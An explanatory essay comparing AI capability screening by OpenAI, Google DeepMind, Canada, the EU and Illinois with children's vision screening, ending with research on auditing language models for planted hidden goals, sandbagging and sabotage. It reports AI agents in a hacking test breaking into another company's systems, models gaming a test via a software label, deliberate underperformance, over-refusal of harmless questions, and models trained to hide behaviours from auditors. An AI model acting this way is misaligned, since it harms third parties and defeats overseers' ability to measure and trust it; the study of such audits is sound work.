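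Astra refused many questions because OpenAI had trained it to avoid dangerous topics, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct, which gives a cautious upper estimate. This adjustment changes the result of the multiple-choice test, so Astra crosses three of the four thresholds instead of two. Screeners in England are cautious in the same way when they fail a child who can't complete the letter test.

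OpenAI concluded that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High. The framework doesn't specify how many test thresholds a model has to cross, so it's unclear whether two out of four would have been enough. Requiring only one would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms, as adding the blur test did in Northern Ireland. Without a stated rule, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's screen is set to catch more cases or to raise fewer false alarms.

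The thresholds also rely on tests that measure the target condition only indirectly. A model that beats most virologists on written questions may or may not help a novice in a laboratory. The letter chart in Northern Ireland had the same problem, since it measured acuity while the researchers were looking for long sight and squints. A closer reference standard would be a study in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model. OpenAI has used such studies before and says that further ones may change its conclusion about Astra.

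Two of the four tests may also have become "saturated", meaning that models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. If every new model crosses a test's threshold, the test no longer helps decide which models to review, and the developer can only review all of them or none.

OpenAI set four more tests for the Critical level. In each, the model predicts the results of unpublished or specialised experiments. Astra crossed none of the thresholds. It came closest on a test of whether altered virus shells would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI says it is difficult to set thresholds for the three newest tests, and it based those thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

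A test can also have a flaw that its scores don't reveal. In an older test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that there was only one, because a label in the test's software contained the words "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading records of what the models had done.

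### Precision and recall

OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", which are other names for positive predictive value and sensitivity. The framework gives no measured figure for either, and the capability results for Astra don't show how often earlier indicative thresholds turned out to be right.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as the test, so it makes little sense to promise high precision for a test on its own. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. If one model in ten has the dangerous capability, 33% of the models the test flags have it. If nine in ten have it, 98% of the flagged models do. The precision of a developer's test could therefore improve greatly over a few years just because most new models had become dangerous.

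A developer could measure the error rates with Begg and Greenes's method, giving a full expert review to the models that crossed the indicative threshold and to a random sample of those that didn't. It would also have to keep the threshold and the definition of a case fixed long enough to collect results, but OpenAI is replacing several of its tests because models have become too capable for them.

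Even then, the sample would be small. If a developer fully reviewed ten models that had stayed under the threshold and found no missed cases, the true share of missed cases among such models could still be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence. The ten models would also provide less information than ten unrelated children, because developers build new models from old ones and the models would probably resemble one another. Researchers could enlarge the sample by testing many versions of a model saved during training, although these would be even more alike.

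The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose member companies have all published frontier AI frameworks. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for cyber risks can be challenging. A school vision service can at least compare its referral threshold with the results of thousands of hospital examinations.

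### A test result as a lower bound

OpenAI's testers try to match a determined attacker by using the highest settings, the best software available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because performance depends on the model's instructions, tools and time, and people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

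A child who does worse on the letter test than they should may get an unnecessary appointment, at which the specialist corrects the mistake. When testers get too little out of an AI model, the model stays under the threshold and passes. The same kind of error that produces false referrals at school therefore produces missed cases at an AI developer, and a missed case doesn't go on to a specialist who could correct it. (A model that deliberately underperforms in a test would have the same effect.)

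Testers can find more cases by giving a model several attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a single attempt will usually miss the ability, but five attempts will include at least one success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved 9 of 10 long hacking scenarios at least once, although its average success rate was 59%. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. A second attempt for an AI model can only add referrals, unlike the retest in southern England, which could only remove them.

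Models also do better with more time. When OpenAI asked Astra to break into a web browser, the model first succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure.

A pass can also go out of date. A model correctly judged to be below a threshold in spring could be above it by autumn, without being changed, because somebody has built better tools for it. OpenAI commits to watching for such advances and reassessing its tests as needed, but the framework sets no date for retesting a released model.

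A low score is hard to use as proof of safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, describes some tests as able to help rule out a threshold but unable to show that a model has reached it (OpenAI, 2026). Such a test needs high sensitivity, but many false alarms are acceptable. If the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, though, scoring just under the threshold doesn't rule the model out. It has to score well below the threshold, by a margin that depends on how much better someone else might do with it.

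High scores can also mislead. A score sets a lower bound on a model's capability only for the tasks in the test, and a model that has memorised the answers may be less capable than its score suggests.

### Astra and the Critical threshold for cyberattacks

The most important use of this process so far came in August 2026, while OpenAI was developing Astra. Under the framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

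On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. Internal tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in programming and hacking, and experts had also assessed the model. OpenAI didn't publish the test scores that prompted this concern. It had rated earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

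OpenAI then took precautions while it sought more evidence. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and planned tests by government agencies and AI safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

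The tests themselves had become a hazard. In a separate incident shortly before, which did not involve Astra, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. A vision service doesn't have to weigh this kind of danger, because a letter chart can't harm people outside the room.

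The further examination had an automated part and an expert part. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, which would have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered two previously unknown flaws.

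In the expert part, OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra successfully attacked the browser after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It also found new flaws in a well-protected operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

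Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and broke into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. The evidence fits the definition only loosely, because the definition refers to "many" well-protected systems and OpenAI describes successful expert-led attacks on two. Still, if test results are lower bounds, those two successes should count for more than Irregular's failures, because Irregular may have got less out of the model. Someone who read "many" strictly could have left Astra at High. OpenAI gives no indicative thresholds for the cyber tests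 in the system card, so outsiders can't tell how far Astra exceeded the Critical threshold.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, after judging its safeguards sufficient. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners had access to its most advanced hacking abilities at first.

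Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical verdict was supposed to have a stronger effect, halting further development of the model until the company had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In August OpenAI halted only the work that didn't meet its new rules, and it restarted the large training run on August 28, four days before announcing the verdict. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on when the new safeguards became good enough, which OpenAI itself judged.

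### Google DeepMind's safety margin

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals more directly with the problem of scores that are too low. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm, and sets a lower "alert threshold" for each. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and plans a response.

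Google's process is closer to a school referral than OpenAI's, because an alert always leads to a closer look. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a page from a service that tracks companies' policies, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. A model can reach that threshold without reaching the critical level, so an alert is comparable to a referral rather than a diagnosis.

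The gap between the two thresholds is there because models improve between assessments. The alert should go off early enough that no later version of the model reaches the critical level before Google DeepMind assesses it again. If *T* is the test score that corresponds to the critical level, *r* is how fast scores rise, *t* is the time until the next assessment and *g* is how much better an outsider might do with the same model, then:

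alert threshold = *T* − *rt* − *g*

Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 70, scores rise by 4 points a month, the next assessment is three months away, and a skilled outsider could add 10 points. The alert threshold should then be 48. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the threshold should drop to 36, or the company should test more often. Google DeepMind doesn't publish a formula like this, but it plans to test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the margin too small.

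The value of *g* depends on who else might use the model. Google DeepMind expects some people to work harder than its own testers to get dangerous help out of a model. It doesn't expect this for AI research, because few others would put more effort into that than Google does. It can also judge a model's ability to do AI research by looking at how much its models are speeding up its own research.

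A wide margin between the alert threshold and the critical level produces more false alerts. If Google DeepMind finds that a model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. Langeslag-Smith and colleagues proposed a similar change to vision screening in New Zealand after finding that many referrals were unnecessary. Both changes carry a similar danger, because false alerts don't show how many more cases a higher threshold will miss.

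Google DeepMind fully assesses every new frontier model before its first public release and screens only later versions. To screen a version, staff check its general test scores and may run quick versions of the dangerous-capability tests. They repeat the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and this could undermine the earlier finding that the risks were acceptable. Many small improvements could add up without any one of them triggering a full assessment, but Google DeepMind reduces this risk by comparing each version with the last one that was fully assessed.

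The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### Safeguards without a verdict

Under the policy it had in 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model hadn't. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among nine developers whose policies cover how often to test.

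Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It released the model with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. It could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company has also treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule the capability out. Astra's High rating in biology is a precaution of this kind. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though any new model could pose a high risk.

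In these cases the developer acts on the screening result without referring the model to experts. In the example of 10,000 children, that would mean treating all 730 referred children without a specialist's diagnosis. The service would treat 35 more children with amblyopia, whom the specialist would have missed, but it would also treat 380 healthy children instead of 19. The cases that the screen missed would still go untreated.

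No eye service would do this, since patching a healthy child's eye for months is unpleasant and could do harm. Unnecessary safeguards on an AI model are easier to accept. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one model to the next, so protecting one more model may take little extra work. A developer can also relax safeguards later if the model proves harmless, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded or undo an attack carried out with it.

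But these precautions have drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. In one test, Astra refused about 2.2% of harmless biology questions, twice the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. At the Critical level, the precaution can include stopping development, which is expensive enough to justify paying for a proper assessment.

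Acting on a screening result protects people only if the safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be in its safeguards, so its promise to apply them commits it to little.

Applying safeguards as a precaution also makes the screen harder to evaluate. If a developer never settles whether the model needed them, it can't calculate even the screen's positive predictive value, which a vision service can work out from its referrals. The developer could solve this by finishing the expert review after release, with the safeguards already in place. The result would still help set the next threshold.

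OpenAI may be moving away from selective review for its largest projects. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a late stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Under such a rule, a low score on an automated test would no longer be enough to avoid closer review.

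## Questionnaires and computing thresholds in law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind choose their own tests and thresholds, but a law needs a first-stage screen that works the same way for every organisation it covers, including those without a large evaluation staff. Governments have tried two that are easy to apply, a questionnaire about what a system does and a count of the computing used to train it.

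Canada's federal government selects AI systems for expert review with a questionnaire, which is closer to vision screening by nurses or teachers than any other method of selecting AI systems. The officials who run a project answer the questions, their score sets an impact level, and that level determines whether experts must review the system. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires this process. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the directive last changed in June 2025. It applies to systems that make or support official decisions about people, such as whether they qualify for a benefit or may enter the country.

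### How the score leads to a review

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* currently has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about the system's impact on people up to 52. The remaining 62 points cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The score as a percentage of 169 determines the system's impact level, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out the review that follows.

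| Impact level | Score | Expert review before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little to no impact) | 0–25% | None |
| 2 (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert |
| 3 (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert |
| 4 (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts and two independent reports |

The referral threshold is therefore the line between levels 1 and 2, at about 44 points. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also required a human to make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. The department's most senior official had to approve a level 3 system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve a level 4 system.

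Because the tool adds up points, a low score in one area can offset a high score in another. A project with the maximum score for impact and zero in every other area would reach 31%, which is only level 2. No real project would score quite like that, but a system that uses little data and could do lasting harm can score lower than a harmless one that draws on many databases. English vision screeners refer a child if either eye does badly, rather than averaging the two.

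Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. For a question about risk, that means treating an unknown risk as a small one. OpenAI does the reverse when it counts a model's refusals as correct answers.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask how the department is managing the risks. If a project earns at least 80% of these points, or 62, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. A project with 49 risk points, or 29%, then falls just below 25% and no longer needs a review. For projects with 44 to 49 points, the department's own account of its precautions can remove the requirement for an outside check.

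At level 2 and above, the experts begin by checking the questionnaire against the project's documents. They use the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* to judge whether any discrepancies point to a different impact level. If the answers need correcting, the experts pause the review until the department has dealt with the problem. They can catch a level 3 project that the department scored at level 2, but no expert sees the projects scored at level 1. Privacy officials are supposed to look at every assessment before publication, but their concern is narrower.

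### A benefits system that scored 30 points

One level 1 assessment shows how much the result depends on the questionnaire answers. Canada recalculates a person's unemployment benefit when new information arrives, which creates about 300,000 work items a year. The responsible department trained a model to predict whether each older recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close claims with no predicted change so that officers can concentrate on the rest.

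In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the project scores 30 points for risk:

| Area | Points | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | Without the system, service would be slow or inefficient |
| Decision | 1 | It concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | Partial automation; effects brief, reversible and small |
| Data | 18 | Personal information, several sources, links to other systems |

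The assessment appears to have used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 points. The project's score of 30 was 24% of the maximum, just inside level 1, and a score of 33 would have put it in level 2. The project earned 29 of 46 points for mitigation (63%), too few for a deduction, but it was already at level 1 without one.

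The officials answered that people claiming unemployment benefits were not particularly vulnerable, that the stakes were not very high, and that the project would have little or no effect on anyone's economic interests. An outsider could reasonably have disagreed with any of these answers, and a small change in the total score would have sent the project to an expert.

Six of the written answers consist of the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, including those meant to explain the effects on people's rights, equality and privacy. The officials also answered that the system connects to other IT systems, which added four risk points, and then that it has no connection to any other system, which added a mitigation point. Correcting the contradiction either way would have left the project at level 1. Expert reviewers check for such errors first, but this project had no expert reviewer.

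The benefits model is a first-stage screen, because it determines which claims an officer examines. The department reports that it "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%". If this means that 90% of the claims it marks as unchanged really are unchanged, one closed claim in ten should have led to a different payment. If it means that the model identifies 90% of the unchanged claims, the figure doesn't show how many people lose money. The department describes closing a claim that deserved a higher benefit as the worst case.

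To catch these errors, officers check a random sample of the claims that the model predicts will stay the same. This is the first half of Begg and Greenes's sampling method. The directive contains no such check on the questionnaire, although examining a few level 1 projects at random would be an easy way to estimate how many of them should have had a review.

### How many assessments, and how accurate

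Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department, but doesn't break them down by level. *CIMM* (2023), a reply to Parliament from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, lists seven of the department's assessments, including those for tools that sort visitor visa applications and applications from spouses, both at level 2. With so few published, their distribution across levels would be a weak guide to the base rate even if every score were right.

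Some systems may never reach the questionnaire, because the department first decides whether its project falls under the directive. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses the government's first public register of its AI systems, which lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Comparing Kaye's count of 22 assessments with those 409 systems exaggerates the gap, because the register came out more than a year later and includes experiments and office tools that make no decisions about anyone. Das and colleagues classify 86% of the systems as internal, but an internal tool can still affect the public, as the benefits model does. Someone would have to check the register entry by entry to find out how many assessments are missing.

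The Secretariat's description of the tool doesn't give its sensitivity or specificity, and the guide for reviewers doesn't report how often they have disagreed with a score. Even a full set of reviews would reveal only false referrals and understated scores at level 2 and above, not the cases missed at level 1.

The limited evidence available concerns the quality of the assessments in general. Benoit Deshaies, who helped to run the process at the Secretariat, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but varied in quality. IT departments had often done the early ones, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff without a background in law or social impacts may be ill-equipped to do them. Assessments tend to be more robust when a department works with the Secretariat's team, but departments don't have to do so. The school nurses in southern England were in a similar position,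 because there were orthoptists nearby who didn't train or supervise them.

### When the screener wants a pass

The officials who complete Canada's questionnaire usually want their project to go ahead, whereas a school nurse gains nothing if a child passes. A higher score makes the project slower and more expensive. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for an expert review, and the department has to find the reviewers, pay any fees and publish the findings or a summary. At level 3, a human must make the final decision, which could remove much of the saving that motivated the project.

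Officials can get a lower score without lying. Many of the questions call for judgement, such as whether an effect is "moderate" or "little to no", and people who have spent a year on a project are likely to think well of it. Their mistakes will mostly lower the score, whereas an inexperienced nurse makes mistakes in both directions.

If every department understated its risk by five points, the Treasury Board could correct for this by lowering the referral threshold by five points. But some departments will be more candid than others. A lower threshold would send more of the candid departments' harmless projects to review, while the least candid departments could still score below it. More training wouldn't solve this, because an official who understands the scoring better also knows which answers affect the score most.

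Publishing the assessments gives departments some reason to answer accurately. Kaye describes immigration lawyers who study them to learn how software sorts their clients' applications. These lawyers have good reason to look for wrong answers. But an assessment contains only what the department chose to write, and outsiders usually can't inspect the system itself.

The government has also tried to make senior officials answerable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had the stated goal to "increase and verify" compliance. Its proposals included having the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each assessment, and the current tool does require departments to approve their assessments. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, would also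 have required that official to send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the rules before launch. Signing makes carelessness riskier for the official, but the assistant deputy minister runs the programme that will use the system, and so has much the same interest as the staff who filled in the form.

The second stage has a milder version of the problem, because the department chooses its own reviewers. The guide recommends experts from outside the department, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. These rules protect the quality of a review, but they don't affect a decision that no review is needed.

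### Training compute as a first filter

The European Union's AI Act sets a numerical threshold, which leaves less room for interpretation. The threshold covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. If training such a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that its capabilities are great enough to pose "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

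The number of operations, known as training compute, is easy to estimate. For the usual kind of language model it is roughly:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The developer knows both figures before training starts. An outsider can check the operation count against the number of chips and how long they ran.

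Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available first filter because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities, can be measured early, and can be verified by other people. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford training runs large enough to cross it. Heim and Koessler would use compute only to pick out models for closer examination, and let that examination determine which safeguards a model needs.

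Unlike a test score, compute also doesn't depend on the testers' skill or the model's cooperation. Photoscreening has the same attraction for young children.

But like photoscreening, compute measures a contributor to the problem rather than the problem itself. A developer can train a small model on a large model's output and get much of the large model's ability with far less computing. A finished model can also do better when given more time on each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute. A specialised biology model could be dangerous even if its training took a fraction of 10²⁵ operations. Conversely, an inefficient training run can exceed the threshold and produce a mediocre model.

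A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate every year as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations would need only about 1.25 × 10²⁴ two years later, and it would not be referred. Cheaper chips also let more developers train models above the threshold. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep catching models of the same ability, but raise it to keep the number of referrals manageable.

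Hooker (2024) doubts the whole approach because of such problems, arguing in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy and that regulators should update the threshold and add other measures. Their defence works well for false referrals, since a closer examination can clear a harmless model and costs little compared with training it. It works less well for missed cases, because a model under the threshold doesn't get the examination meant to correct the filter's mistakes.

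The Act tries to deal with both errors. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as its capabilities or number of users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the Commission can refer a model that has passed the first screen, but only if someone notices the model.

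The duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining developers who ignore them. An amendment postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Unclear as a third result

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, such as choosing job applicants, so a company has to compare its system with a list of legal categories. This is closer to Canada's questionnaire than to a compute threshold. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 systems under the draft law. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk,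 and couldn't tell whether the other 40% were high-risk.

How companies handle unclear results matters more than most adjustments to a threshold. The strict rules would apply to 58% of the systems if companies treated every unclear one as high-risk, and to 18% if they treated them all as low-risk.

Suppose that high-risk systems are as common among the unclear ones as among the clear ones, at 18 out of 60, or 30%. Then 12 of the 40 unclear systems in every 100 are really high-risk, which makes 30 in all. Treating unclear as a fail catches all 30, but only 52% of the referrals are correct. Treating it as a pass produces no false referrals and misses 12 of the 30, for a sensitivity of 60%. (This assumes that appliedAI was right about all the clear cases. The systems were also not a random sample of those in use, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.)

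The orthoptists in southern England could retest a child with a doubtful result, but a company that rereads an ambiguous legal category will find it just as ambiguous. The company needs different information, such as a regulator's ruling or worked examples of systems that fall inside and outside the category. Each ruling could also settle the question for other companies with similar systems, whereas retesting a child helps only that child.

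A company that has to resolve the doubt itself has the same incentive as a Canadian department. The 40% therefore matters even if most of the unclear systems are harmless, because it shows how often a company could choose the cheaper answer without saying anything plainly false. The law has changed since 2023, so the share may be different now. Repeating the study with the final text, and having several lawyers classify each system separately, would show how much the doubt has shrunk and how often lawyers who feel sure of their answers disagree.

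### Auditing every large developer

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028 and apply to every large developer, regardless of how it scores on a questionnaire or what test results it reports.

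Size is still a kind of screen, and it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. But there are few large frontier developers, so sending all of them to expert review doesn't overwhelm the reviewers the way sending every five-year-old in England to a hospital would. Whether reviewing every large developer is worth the money depends on the price of an audit and the harm from a missed case. The law also covers developers rather than individual models, so an annual audit may come months after a risky release.

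An interested party can still bias the second stage. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and there is no first-stage result to check the verdict against.

Reviewing everyone does reveal missed cases, as it did in Northern Ireland. If Illinois auditors examine every large developer with equal care, whatever the company's own tests found, researchers could compare the audits with those tests to see which problems the tests missed.

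## Testing automated AI audits on planted flaws

Illinois's auditors must be good at finding flaws to reveal what developers' own tests missed. Vision researchers check a screen against a full eye examination, but no examination of an AI model is thorough enough to serve as a reference standard. As a partial substitute, researchers train a model to have a particular flaw, give it to an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is, and see whether the auditor finds it. The share of planted flaws that auditors find is the closest thing AI auditing has to a measured sensitivity.

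The target condition in these audits is a bad habit or hidden aim, such as flattering every user, favouring one country in policy discussions or sabotaging the developer's work. The automated tests in OpenAI's framework test for dangerous abilities instead.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams of colleagues to identify the goal. Three of the four teams succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). But a team can take such a test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, and skilled auditors are hard to recruit. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore introduced three auditing agents, AI systems that carry out parts of an audit on their own.

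The first agent played the same game as the human teams and won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The gain is modest, since four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce at least one success 43% of the time. Either the copies kept making the same mistakes, or the pooling lost some right answers among the wrong ones.

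The second agent writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher has already named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This is an easier job, like checking a child for a squint that the parents have already noticed. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

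### Fifty-six flawed models

AuditBench applies the same idea on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, with one behaviour in each copy. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 flawed models.

An AI investigator questioned each model for a fixed time and listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another AI model compared the guesses with the actual behaviour, and the audit succeeded if at least one matched. The investigator audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

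With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a helper model to write many varied prompts for the flawed model to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internal workings did less well. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the rate to 22.3%, partly because the model began reporting faults it didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

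The investigator's skill mattered as well as the tool. In two thirds of the runs where a simple version of the best tool was available, the investigator never used it.

Success also depended heavily on the flaw. Through conversation alone, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. In one version of the model that was biased against AI regulation, it found the bias once in 16 runs, compared with 15 times when it had the best tool. This bias may be harder to find because it appears only if somebody raises the subject, whereas indiscriminate flattery appears in almost every reply.

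Newer methods have not improved this figure much. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. An investigator using this add-on succeeded on AuditBench 59% of the time. They report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, which would reduce the lead to one point. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to expose a hidden behaviour without knowing what triggers it, by briefly retraining the model on a small fixed set of examples. The method works in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it with other kinds of audit.

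### Audits of models with nothing planted

AuditBench can't be used to measure specificity, because all 56 of its models are flawed. The scoring rule makes this a serious gap. An investigator who always lists ten faults would also report faults in every model that had none. Anyone who had seen the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and include the correct one 71% of the time without examining the model.

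The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has run a game that does include healthy models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two were "sandbagging", or deliberately scoring below their true ability on some tests. The other three were benign, although the team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbagging models. It caught one of the two and wrongly accused all three benign models.

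The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. They identified the sandbagging model they had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. As with OpenAI's precautionary safeguards, a developer can use it without first confirming that there is a problem.

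*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result on an easier test. The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it from auditors. They also included two benign versions. One researcher with an automated audit tool identified all five correctly within two hours. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

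| Audit | Planted flaw found | Flagged without the planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, conversation only | 35.5% of runs | No such models |
| AuditBench, best original tool | 58.0% of runs | No such models |
| Sandbagging game, first phase | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
| Sabotage game, researcher with tool | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models |
| Introspection add-on, looking for sandbagging | 33.0% of responses | 15.8% of responses |

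The two games included very few models. Even with a perfect score in the sabotage game, the true sensitivity could be as low as 37% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models and a single team of auditors.

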